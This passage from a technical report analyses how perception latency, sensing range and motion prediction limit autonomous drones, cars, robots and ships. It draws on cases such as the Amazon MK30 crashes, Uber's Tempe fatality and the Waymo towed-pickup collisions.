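Cutting the processing delay from 100 ms to 3.5 ms raises the limit by 30% for the sluggish drone and by 60% for the agile one. A drone that takes a third of a second to move out of the way gains little from saving the last few milliseconds of processing. Doubling the sensing range doubles the limit for both.

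But the sensing range differs for every object. With f = 600, a tree trunk 30 cm wide covers 6 pixels at 30 metres, while the 10 mm wire covers only one pixel at 6 metres. A speed that is safe among trees can therefore be much too fast near wires. Software that accepts a detection only after several consecutive frames also increases τ, by 67 ms for three frames at 30 frames a second.

Two later papers make the calculation more realistic. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) adds the time a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) needs to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. In its experiments, a drone flew towards a pole ten times at each speed. Ideal distance data and distances estimated from a stereo camera were tested in separate series, so that sensing errors would not be mistaken for the effects of delay.

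*RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) also covers moving obstacles, so the limit applies to the closing speed. If a drone can handle a closing speed of 12 m/s and a ball flies towards it at 10 m/s, the drone can approach the ball at no more than 2 m/s. The paper also accounts for the time the tracker takes to confirm a threat. It requires a safe distance throughout the encounter, because a drone that would be clear of the obstacle at the moment of crossing may hit its edge before then.

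### Event cameras

Each pixel in an event camera independently sends a signal, called an event, whenever its brightness changes by more than a set amount. The output is a stream of pixel positions and times. Because the camera has no exposure and takes no frames, the output has no motion blur and the software doesn't have to wait for the next frame.

When a drone moves, every edge in the scene produces events in its event camera. To find a thrown ball, the software has to work out which events the drone's own motion caused and look for an object among the rest. Ordinary vision algorithms work on images, so researchers have had to write new ones for event data.

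Falanga, Kleber and Scaramuzza built such a system with an overall latency of 3.5 ms. Using only onboard sensors and computing, their quadrotor avoided several obstacles of different sizes and shapes at relative speeds of up to 10 m/s, indoors and outdoors. At 10 m/s, an object travels 3.5 centimetres during the delay, compared with 33 centimetres between two frames of an ordinary 30-frame-per-second camera.

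Bonazzi, Vogt and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Low-Latency Event-based Obstacle Avoidance on a FPGA-Drone*, cut the latency further, to about 2.14 ms. At 10 m/s that saves another 1.4 centimetres, which will rarely determine whether a drone avoids an obstacle. They also compared their event-based model with one that used ordinary colour images. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and false detections, the event-based model scored 0.73 and the image model 0.06. They attribute the gap to overfitting (the image model had learned its training examples too closely), so it may be due to the training at least as much as the camera.

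IEEE Spectrum's *Event camera helps drone dodge thrown objects* calls it a little surprising that event cameras offer so little latency advantage at lower speeds. The table above shows why. The article also mentions other benefits, such as good performance in the dark and when facing the sun, which may matter more for a delivery drone than the milliseconds saved. Dodging a ball is also weak evidence that a drone can avoid wires. When a wire appears to move along its own length, brightness barely changes except at its ends, so an event camera may record very little of it.

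### What a known race course removes

Autonomous racing drones seem to contradict this caution. They exceed 80 km/h and accelerate at more than 4 g, according to *Agile Drone Flight*, a page by the Robotics and Perception Group, Scaramuzza's laboratory in Zurich. In June 2022 the group's drone Swift beat three human champions around a course of gates, using an onboard camera and computer.

Blur and delay are as bad in drone racing as anywhere, but the software has the positions of the gates before the start, so the sensing range s in the speed formula no longer limits how early it can plan a turn. It has to recognise only one kind of object, of known size, so it can calculate the distance to a gate from its apparent width. If blur hides a gate for a few frames, the drone keeps flying towards where the gate should be, and the next clear view corrects its estimate of its own position. The course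 also has no unexpected obstacles, such as a newly strung wire, and the only loss in a crash is a drone.

The group has since trained drones to turn raw camera pixels directly into control commands. Its *Drone Racing* page reports that the drones learned to point the camera at parts of the scene with many visual features, without being specifically rewarded for it. This approach removes some of the engineering, but the drones are still flying around a racetrack. The victory over the champions shows that control and processing can be fast enough for flight at 80 km/h, but not whether a drone can find an unexpected obstacle at that speed.

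### Amazon's delivery drones

Delivery drones meet unexpected obstacles every day. Amazon's MK30 takes off vertically on six propellers, then cruises on wings at about 67 mph (30 m/s). It drops packages of up to 5 pounds from about 13 feet. Its accidents are the best documented in the field, and they have several causes.

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones shut off their propellers at heights of 217 and 183 feet over the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, says that faulty lidar readings caused the software to register that the drones had landed. For one of the crashes, the NTSB gave the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication "from a recent software update", according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. The cause was therefore a perception error, though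 it concerned the drones' own height rather than the position of an obstacle.

Two other points about the crashes are less certain. Bloomberg, citing the NTSB, wrote that the update had made the lidar easier for rain to confuse, but according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. Bloomberg's sources also said that the older MK27 had two metal switches underneath that closed on contact with the ground. It accepted a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed, so a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the propellers. Amazon calls Bloomberg's report misleading and says it found other ways to replicate the switches. Even without the switches, the software could have flagged the reading as false, because a drone at 217 feet would take more than three and a half seconds to reach the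 ground even in free fall.

The most serious collisions with an obstacle happened on 1 October 2025 in Tolleson, Arizona, where two MK30s hit the boom of the same construction crane nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the agency's records, gives this sequence for the first one:

- At about 6:58 a.m., Amazon's ground crew scanned the surroundings from a rooftop and found no obstructions. They normally did this twice a day, and the next scan was due around midday.
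- Between 7:30 and 8:00, workers put up the crane. Its boom reached about 197 feet, and the drones' planned altitude was about 200.
- At 9:49, the first drone hit the boom. Its data end about 150 feet short of the crane, at about 200 feet above the ground.

The crew's information was therefore correct when they collected it but almost three hours out of date when the drone arrived. This is the same kind of error as a late detection, but on a much longer timescale. A nominal clearance of 3 feet is also too small to allow for ordinary errors in altitude.

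An onboard system that detected the crane would have made up for the old scan. By the formula above, a drone flying at 30 m/s with half a second of latency needs about 70 metres of warning to move 5 metres sideways at 3 m/s². At that distance, a boom 2 metres wide still covers 17 pixels with f = 600. The crane was also standing still in daylight, with 10 miles of visibility, so neither blur nor latency is a likely explanation for missing it.

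The factual reports give no probable cause and don't state whether the drones' sensors registered the crane. According to CNA's *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*, Amazon said within days that there "wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them", and it added visual inspections for cranes. Either the perception system worked as designed, as Amazon's statement implies, and the design didn't protect a cruising drone from a crane, or the system failed on both drones. The evidence fits both explanations, and neither supports relying on onboard sensors to detect obstacles that a ground survey misses.

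A simpler measure would also have prevented the second collision: a rule that closes a route when a drone on it is lost without explanation. NTSB Reports (2025) shows that the second drone left the delivery centre at 9:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first drone's data stopped. The second drone's data show a drop of about 145 feet in four seconds and end 160 feet beyond the crane. FLYING notes that it is unclear whether the descent began before the impact, but a fall that steep, ending on the far side of the boom, looks more like that of a drone that had already collided.

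Cables have caused at least two accidents. In Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden, but landed safely. In autumn 2026, another hit a fibre-optic cable after a delivery in Huntington Woods, Michigan, and lost a propeller. The drone also struck a garage and became entangled in power lines, according to the preliminary Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) report quoted in Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*.

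*Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), one of the FAA's environmental papers, describes the MK30 climbing vertically after the drop and then following its route back. If it climbed exactly where it had descended, it would be very unlikely to hit a cable it had missed on the way down. It probably moved sideways in between, either because of wind or to find a clear place to drop the package. The customer in Michigan saw the drone under the wire before it started to climb.

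Amazon says the MK30 can avoid obstacles that satellite images don't show, such as clotheslines, according to WSVN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*. In these two cases it did not avoid a cable. The most natural explanation is that the drone failed to detect the cable, which is thin and may be hard to pick out against branches or sky. But the drone may also lack a good view straight up, or it may have detected the cable and misjudged the distance. The FAA opened investigations of both accidents. The NTSB declined to investigate the one in Waco and had not decided about the other when WOWO's *NTSB gathering information after Amazon delivery drone crashes onto Michigan garage* appeared.

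A drone can hit one obstacle while avoiding another, as happened during a test in Pendleton on 21 February 2025. Amazon staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above an MK30 that was hovering there. The MK30 detected the drone overhead, descended to get away from it and struck the cart. After landing, it rose again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the probable cause as the aircraft's failure to keep clear of an obstacle. This could mean that the MK30 missed the cart, which would be a perception error, or that it detected the cart but gave more weight to the drone above, which would not be.

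No cause has been made public for the crash of an MK30 drone into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, on 4 February 2026. Amazon told Fox Business at the time that it was still investigating.

### Why a collision course is hard to see

Other aircraft are a different kind of obstacle because they approach fast and the drone has to start its manoeuvre while they are still far away. Engineers use the term "detect and avoid" for the function that finds these aircraft and keeps the drone clear of them.

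An aircraft on a collision course hardly moves across the camera's view. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at constant speeds and will collide in T seconds. Let V be the velocity of the other aircraft relative to the drone. Its position relative to the drone is then

R = −V·T

As T shrinks, R gets shorter but keeps the same direction. If the drone holds its heading, the other aircraft stays at one point in the image and only grows. An aircraft that will pass at a safe distance drifts sideways. Software that looks for moving dots therefore picks out the harmless aircraft more easily than the dangerous one.

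An approaching aircraft's apparent size also grows slowly at first. It is inversely proportional to the time T left before impact, so it doubles each time T halves. One that covers 5 pixels twenty seconds before impact covers 10 pixels at ten seconds and 20 pixels at five seconds.

The camera system in *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) can track an aircraft with 95% probability only if the aircraft covers at least 14 pixels. With the cameras used, this limits the range to about 163 times the aircraft's frontal size, which is 287 metres for a six-rotor drone and 525 metres for a larger winged one. In head-on encounters, the system has 14.35 and 13.12 seconds to react, respectively, which implies closing speeds of 20 and 40 m/s.

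Crewed aircraft leave a drone less time to react. By the same rule, a Bell 407 helicopter with a frontal size of 4.27 metres comes into range at about 700 metres. If it flies at 60 m/s towards a drone approaching at 30 m/s, they meet in less than eight seconds. Accelerating at 3 m/s², the drone would need more than eight seconds to move 100 metres sideways but only four and a half to descend 30 metres. Descending is the better option, as long as there is no cart, roof or tree underneath.

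### US rules for flight beyond the operator's sight

A drone avoids much of this difficulty when the other aircraft broadcasts its position through ADS-B Out, a satellite-based transponder signal. The US rules now being prepared depend heavily on that signal. Until they take effect, companies need case-by-case exemptions to fly drones beyond visual line of sight. Amazon flew in Arizona under one such exemption.

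The FAA published a proposed rule for routine flights, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, explains that it would give drones the presumptive right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. The drone would have to yield:

- if the crewed aircraft broadcasts its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative
- in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C)
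- if the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- over the most densely populated areas

Elsewhere, the pilot of an aircraft without such a device would have to give way to the drone, but may only be able to find it by looking out of the window. At 500 metres, a drone 1.76 metres across spans 0.2 degrees, less than half the width of the full moon, and on a collision course it doesn't appear to move. The proposal would therefore make the pilot responsible for avoiding a collision, which the pilot often can't do.

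The best argument for the rule is that it pushes owners to fit a device that makes their aircraft easy for every drone to find, which could improve safety more than a better camera would. Industry comments have raised portable devices as an option for aircraft without a built-in transmitter. But until owners install these devices, a drone with the right of way still needs to detect aircraft that don't broadcast.

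According to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*, more than half of the comments in the original consultation were about right ofway. In January 2026 the FAA asked for more comments on that subject and on electronic devices. A later Government Accountability Office report found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

The Transportation Department's chief of staff, Pete Meachum, said the already public version of the rule "is very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The final rule had been under White House review since 10 July 2026. Shortly before the legal deadline of 7 December, AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the FAA had not yet issued it.

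## Predicting where others will go and what they intend

Even when sensors locate a pedestrian to within a few centimetres, the software can be wrong about where she will be in three seconds. It has to estimate her current motion from past measurements, project that motion forward, and often infer what she is trying to do.

Suppose a pedestrian is walking and the software estimates her speed as zero. The next few measurements should expose this error about her present motion. If the software has her speed right but predicts that she will stay on the pavement when she is about to turn into the road, the error is in her future path. An error about intention is harder to find in a log. The software may have measured her motion correctly and considered both staying and crossing, but given crossing a probability of 2% because she was standing at a bus stop, when she only wanted to reach the shop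 opposite.

### How a forecaster produces several paths

A learned forecaster typically takes the last second or two of each road user's track and predicts a fixed number of possible paths, often six, with a probability for each. Each path is a list of positions, for example one for every tenth of a second.

A prediction network needs to output several paths because the average of two likely outcomes can be an impossible one. If half of all cyclists pass a traffic island on the left and half on the right, a network that can output only one path and is trained to minimise its average squared error will predict a path straight into the island. Developers therefore let the network predict several paths and, in training, often correct only the one closest to what the cyclist did, which leaves the others free to cover other manoeuvres. A second part of the training raises the probability the network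 assigns to the closest path.

This works well for common manoeuvres. A rare one, such as crossing a wide road far from any crossing, produces few corrections, so the network may never learn a path for it, or may learn one but give it almost no probability.

### What displacement error leaves out

Researchers usually score forecasts by displacement error, the distance between the predicted position and the actual one. If x̂(t) is the predicted position at step t, x(t) the actual position and T the last step, the average and final displacement errors are

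ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖x̂(t) − x(t)‖

FDE = ‖x̂(T) − x(T)‖

Suppose 100 people are standing at a kerb. Over the next three seconds, 95 stay there and five walk into the road at 1.5 m/s. One forecaster predicts that everybody will stay. For the five who cross, it is wrong by 1.5, 3 and 4.5 metres after one, two and three seconds, an average of 3 metres. Over all 100 people, its average displacement error (ADE) is only 0.15 metres. A second forecaster predicts all five crossings but places everybody 0.3 metres from their true position. Only the second forecaster would make a car brake, but its ADE is 0.3 metres, twice the first forecaster's.

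When a forecaster outputs several paths, benchmarks commonly score only the path closest to the truth. If a road user crosses, a forecaster that included a crossing path gets full credit, even if it gave that path a probability so low that a planner would ignore it. To address this, one measure in Argoverse, a public forecasting benchmark, adds (1 − p)² to the error at the path's endpoint, where p is the probability the forecaster gave the closest path.

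Even this correction is weak for rare events. Suppose two forecasters both predict the waiting path and the crossing path perfectly, but one gives crossing its true probability of 5% and the other gives it 1%. Over 100 people, their average penalties are 0.0475 and 0.0491. Understating the probability of crossing fivefold changes the score by less than 0.002, which would be hard to distinguish from noise on a leaderboard.

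Displacement error also treats every direction alike, so a metre of error along the pavement counts as much as a metre into the car's lane. Measuring how the error changes the car's plan, as the Honda study did for hidden road users, avoids this but makes the score depend on the planner used. A simpler precaution is to report errors separately for people who stepped into the road, so that averaging them with small errors for everyone else doesn't obscure them.

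### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains the most detailed public record of a prediction failure in an automated car.

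Nothing blocked the car's view of Herzberg. Its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. The software kept tracking her in some form until the crash, but it misinterpreted what it was tracking.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
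| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

None of the paths predicted by Uber's software led across the road. The software based each path on the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on the object's class. It typically gave a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane. It gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary.

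Whenever the software changed Herzberg's class, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no measured speed, so its estimate of her current motion and its forecast were both wrong. When the class stayed the same for a moment, the software regained a short history but combined it with the goal of a vehicle or cyclist, and predicted that she would travel along the lane.

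The software might have predicted that Herzberg would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. It assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could use their observed speed to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as one. Without a goal for her, it depended on her measured motion, which it discarded each time it changed her classification.

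At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph. Firm but ordinary braking, at 2.7 m/s², would have stopped it in time. By the time the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained, and stopping would have required more than 8 m/s².

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². If avoiding a collision required more, the software held off braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

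The operator, who was supposed to be the safeguard, looked down about six seconds before impact towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up one second before impact, began to steer 0.02 seconds before it and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Her video-service account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console.

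The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one in autumn 2017. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

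The human failure doesn't make the software failure less important. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they regularly met people crossing outside crosswalks. The operators' training covered such pedestrians, but Uber's software assigned them no goal.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new version classified Herzberg correctly at 88 metres, started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided her. Uber ran the simulation itself, on a case its engineers already knew, so the result can't show how the software would handle another pedestrian behaving unusually. It also can't show which change mattered most, because the new version included other changes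 as well.

The Volvo's own emergency braking, a much simpler system, might also have helped, but Uber had switched it off, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing and found that its system would have avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real results could have been worse, but this ordinary driver-assistance feature would probably still have done better than the experimental system that replaced it.

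### Two collisions with one towed pickup

The software misinterpreted Herzberg's motion and did not classify her consistently. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, two driverless Waymo cars had trouble with an ordinary pickup truck because of how it was moving.

A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along a central turning lane, at an angle that left part of the pickup sticking out into the adjacent traffic lane. A Waymo approaching from behind in that traffic lane touched the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had passengers, nobody was hurt, and the relative speeds were low.

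Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which made the software mispredict the pickup's motion. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), which reproduces Waymo's filing, adds that the pickup's rearmost axle had a large steering angle. The pickup therefore never lined up behind the tow truck the way a trailer would.

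Neither document gives the path that the software predicted, but such an error can arise because many motion models assume that a vehicle travels in the direction its body points, as nearly all wheeled vehicles do. If a vehicle moving at 10 m/s points 15 degrees away from its actual direction of travel, its predicted position drifts about 2.6 metres sideways from its actual path every second. The software in a following car would then predict that its lane would be clear about a second later.

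Each new measurement should have contradicted a forecast like that. If the software predicts for several seconds that a truck will leave the lane and the truck stays, its forecasts for that truck are unreliable, whatever the reason. A planner can compare each road user's recent forecasts with what happened. When the forecasts keep failing, it can extrapolate from the measured motion instead and leave a wide margin. Cruise's car could have used the same check on the rear half of the articulated bus in San Francisco.

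The second collision shows that cars running the same software can repeat one another's mistakes. Every Waymo with that software would have misjudged the strange load in much the same way, and several of them can meet the same moving obstacle. The risk is smaller in human traffic because two drivers who misjudge a load may not do so for exactly the same reason. Waymo calls the combination exceptionally rare, which is plausible, but its rarity gave little protection once the truck was on a street that Waymo's cars used. The company updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

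### Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross

Völz, Mielenz and colleagues describe a car and a pedestrian both approaching a crosswalk where the pedestrian has the right of way. The car has to stop if she intends to cross, but stopping for every pedestrian who is only walking past along the pavement would needlessly hold up traffic.

Researchers usually treat predicting a pedestrian's intent as a yes-or-no question: given about half a second of video, will the person start to cross one or two seconds later? The cues include the person's distance from the kerb, whether they are slowing down, which way their head and body face, whether others nearby are crossing, whether there is a crosswalk or traffic light, and the car's speed and distance from the person.

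None of these cues has a fixed meaning. People may look at an approaching car because they want to step out or because they have decided to wait for it. Suppose 60% of people who are about to cross glance at the car, and 30% of those who are not. On a street where half of the people at the kerb cross, someone who glances has a 67% chance of crossing. On a street where only one in ten crosses, the chance is 18%. A car whose model was trained on the first street will brake far too often on the second.

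Most of this research uses two datasets from the same group at York University in Toronto. JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) has 346 short clips, and PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) has about six hours of driving in Toronto. For PIE, the researchers asked people to watch the videos and judge whether each pedestrian wanted to cross, so the labels record what observers thought, which can differ from what the pedestrian wanted and from what she then did. *PIE: A Large-Scale Dataset and Models for Pedestrian Intention Estimation and Trajectory Prediction* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) reported 79% accuracy for its intention model.

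Accuracy depends heavily on which pedestrians a test includes. In *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (2021), Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos tested a model that was correct for 87% of samples in the PIE dataset and 85% in the full JAAD dataset. When they restricted JAAD to people who were crossing or seemed about to, its accuracy was 58%. The full dataset includes many pedestrians who show no sign of crossing, and a model is correct on those if it predicts that they won't cross. A car mostly needs predictions for people in the harder, restricted group.

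Models also perform worse on datasets they were not trained on. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022) trained leading models on one dataset and tested them on another. Even models that had done well on unseen videos from their own dataset generalised poorly. Different base rates, as in the example of the glance, are one likely reason. Differences in camera height, street width and local habits may also contribute. For a company moving its cars to a new city, this kind of test is a better guide to how they will perform than a high score on familiar streets.

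Researchers have more recently tried vision-language models, which may bring broader knowledge of street scenes. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2025) found that giving such models the car's speed and its changes over time, with prompts that emphasised timing, improved accuracy by up to 19.8%. This gain may not carry over to automated cars. In recorded drives, a human driver often slows because he has already judged that somebody will cross, so the car's speed reflects his prediction. An automated car has no such driver, and if it slows because of its own forecast, its speed provides no independent evidence that somebody will cross.

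### Intentions that depend on the car

A vehicle's own actions also influence what others do. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb may step out if the car slows and stay put if it doesn't, so she may have no settled intention for a camera to detect.

It helps to separate a pedestrian's goal from her timing. She may want to cross the road well before a car arrives, but whether she crosses in front of that car depends partly on what it does. Suppose the probability that she crosses now is 80% if the car slows and 10% if it keeps its speed. If drivers in the training data slowed in half of such encounters, a forecaster that ignores the car's behaviour will learn 45%, which is wrong in both cases. If the car brakes because of that forecast, she will probably cross, and the forecast will seem right.

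A useful forecast therefore gives a separate probability for each action the car could take. But the car shouldn't drive on just because that would probably make a pedestrian wait. A 10% chance that someone steps in front of a moving car is far too high to accept, so the car has to keep its speed low enough to stop.

Not all pedestrians respond, either. Herzberg was already crossing when the radar first detected her. The NTSB could not determine whether she had failed to notice the car, misjudged its speed or wrongly assumed that it would brake for her.

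A car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, hit a bus in Mountain View, California, on 14 February 2016. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the car had moved to the right-hand edge of a wide lane to prepare for a right turn, but sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. It stopped, let some traffic pass, and then angled back towards the centre of the lane at about 2 mph. Its front left side struck the side of the bus, which was coming up from behind at 15 mph.

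A Google self-driving car hit a bus after detecting it but wrongly predicting that it would yield. The software made this prediction because the car was ahead of the bus, and the test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same. Insurance Journal's *Google Takes Partial Blame After Self-Driving Car Hit Bus* (2016) reports from the company's filing that contact came three seconds later. A bus at 15 mph covers 20 metres in that time and can stop within that distance by braking at little more than 1 m/s², so it could easily have yielded. The bus driver evidently did not plan to, and Google supposed that he had expected the car to stay where it was.

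Google reviewed thousands of variations of the encounter in simulation and changed the software to reflect that buses and other large vehicles yield less often. That gives the car a better starting estimate, but the car could also have updated its estimate as it watched the bus. Suppose it began with a 90% probability that the bus would yield, and that 90% of yielding drivers visibly slow within a second and a half. If the bus has not slowed by then, the probability falls to 47%. A car moving at 2 mph can stop within a few centimetres, so waiting for the bus to slow has almost no downside.

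### The freezing robot problem

A planner that never assumes others will make room can avoid the mistake with the bus, but in dense traffic it may have nowhere to go. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem. Once a scene becomes complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements.

One route to freezing is uncertainty that grows with time. Imagine a robot 0.8 metres wide facing two people who are walking towards it, 3 metres apart. Each takes up 0.3 metres on either side of their centre, and could drift sideways at up to 0.5 m/s. The gap that is certain to stay open after t seconds is

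3 − 2(0.3 + 0.5t) = 2.4 − t

After 1.6 seconds the gap is narrower than the robot. If the people are four seconds away, the planner finds no safe path between them, although they will very probably leave plenty of space.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that more accurate forecasts of each person's movement, the aim of much research, do not address the root of the problem. He says the same of limiting how far the uncertainty may grow, an approach that relies on the robot measuring everyone's positions again a moment later. Even a planner that knew every person's future path exactly would find no way past a group walking shoulder to shoulder across a corridor, because those paths leave no gap. Real people would shift a little and let the robot pass, but the forecast lacks that response because it treats their paths as independent of the robot's.

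This argument is convincing for crowds in which people make room, but less so for a bus, which may keep going. Trautman's example also assumes that the group would have walked on unchanged without the robot, so the "perfect" forecast is accurate only if the robot is absent.

Robots can have the same weakness without ever stopping completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the idea to a car that creeps across an intersection, and to the opposite error of robots merging into foot traffic too fast. In one experiment it cites, performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. In another, a robot froze only at 0.55, so a developer who counts only complete stops would miss most of the problem.

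### Planning for other people's reactions

Interaction-aware planning treats the movements of the robot and the people around it as one joint problem. Trautman and Krause's method, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate range of possible paths for the robot and for each person. It then combines them into joint futures and gives less weight to those in which two of them come too close. At each moment, a pair at a distance d contributes a factor of

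w = 1 − α·exp(−d²/(2h²))

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other, and h sets the distance over which they do so. With α = 0.99 and h = 0.5 metres, a pair whose centres are 1 metre apart gets a factor of 0.87. At 0.25 metres the factor is 0.13, and at zero distance it is 0.01.

In the corridor, a future in which everyone walks straight on has a tiny weight because it ends in a collision, while one in which two people each move slightly aside and the robot goes between them has a much larger weight. The robot takes the first step of its path in the most probable joint future, then measures everyone's positions again and repeats the calculation.

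Trautman tested the method in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. A version that also considered several possible destinations for each person performed about as well as humans steering the robot remotely, at densities close to one person per square metre. A planner that predicted people independently behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A reactive planner, which responded only to its immediate surroundings, became inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

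The experiment used real crowds rather than simulated ones, which makes the evidence stronger than most in this field. But cameras above the hall tracked the people, so the robot didn't have to detect them from its own position, where diners would have hidden one another. The robot also moved slowly among people who could step around it. The result supports modelling cooperation, but it doesn't show that a car can rely on as much cooperation at 30 mph.

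Joint planning takes a lot of computation because the number of combined futures grows exponentially with the number of people and time steps. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017), one common approach needs on the order of 2^(2nT) samples for n people and T steps ahead. That is about a billion samples for three people over five steps, and about a billion billion for six people over the same five steps. Practical planners therefore have to leave out most combinations. *Finding the Easy Way Through* (2025) points out that planners that work in stages typically remove any path that might collide before they consider how others would react, which leaves them prone to freezing.

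### Relying on others to give way

An interaction-aware planner compares many possible actions, predicts how others would respond to each, and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. If its predictions are too optimistic for a few actions, those actions will look better than they are, and the planner is especially likely to pick one of them. Predictions that are accurate on average can therefore be too optimistic for the manoeuvres the car carries out.

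Recorded traffic is of limited help because it shows only how people responded to what human drivers did. It contains few examples of drivers cutting into gaps they judged too small, so the model has little data for predicting how a bus driver would react to a car that did this.

A planner therefore needs to estimate how much cooperation to expect in each encounter. *AVOCADO* (2024) tests a method that adjusts this estimate as it observes the other agents. Its tests mixed cooperative agents, which moved out of the way, with agents that did not. The adaptive method had the highest success rate of the planners compared. A variant biased towards expecting little cooperation did worse, and one biased towards expecting a lot did worst of the variants. The order could change with the mix of agents, but it makes sense that expecting too much cooperation hurt performance, since a planner has little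 time to recover when an agent doesn't move aside.

For a car, the practical compromise is to commit in stages. It can edge forwards to signal that it is merging, stop before it blocks the other vehicle, and continue only when that vehicle has begun to slow. This resembles the contingency planning described for hidden road users, except that the car's first movement also gives the other driver something to respond to. The plan keeps the car from freezing and stays safe if nobody yields.

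The point where the car must stop is easy to misjudge. In Mountain View, stopping would not have been enough once the car's front corner was in the path of the bus. Caution is even harder when merging onto a motorway. At 30 m/s, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 64 metres to stop, so it has to decide whether to rely on the driver behind while much of the slip road is still ahead.

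## Detecting small craft and reading intentions at sea

Two ships that start 4 kilometres apart and sail head-on at 12 knots (6.2 m/s) each take more than five minutes to meet. Half a second of processing delay therefore matters much less at sea than on a road. The harder tasks for a ship's software are to detect low boats among the waves early enough to act, and to judge what other ships will do under traffic rules written for people.

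### How a small boat disappears

Waves can hide a low boat in open water. Suppose the waves are 2 metres high and 50 metres apart, and a kayaker sits in a trough with the top of her head 1 metre above the bottom. The nearest crest is 25 metres away and 1 metre higher than her head. A camera 10 metres above the average water level can see her over that crest only from within 250 metres. Raising the camera to 30 metres extends that distance to 750 metres.

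Waves of that length pass about every six seconds, so she keeps appearing and disappearing. A tracker that deletes a road user after a second or two without a detection might lose her in every trough. A ship's tracker can keep a track for longer without a detection, because a kayak moves only a few metres while it is hidden. A passing ship can block the view for longer than a wave does. A ship 200 metres long travelling at 12 knots takes half a minute to clear the line between a stationary camera and a stationary boat.

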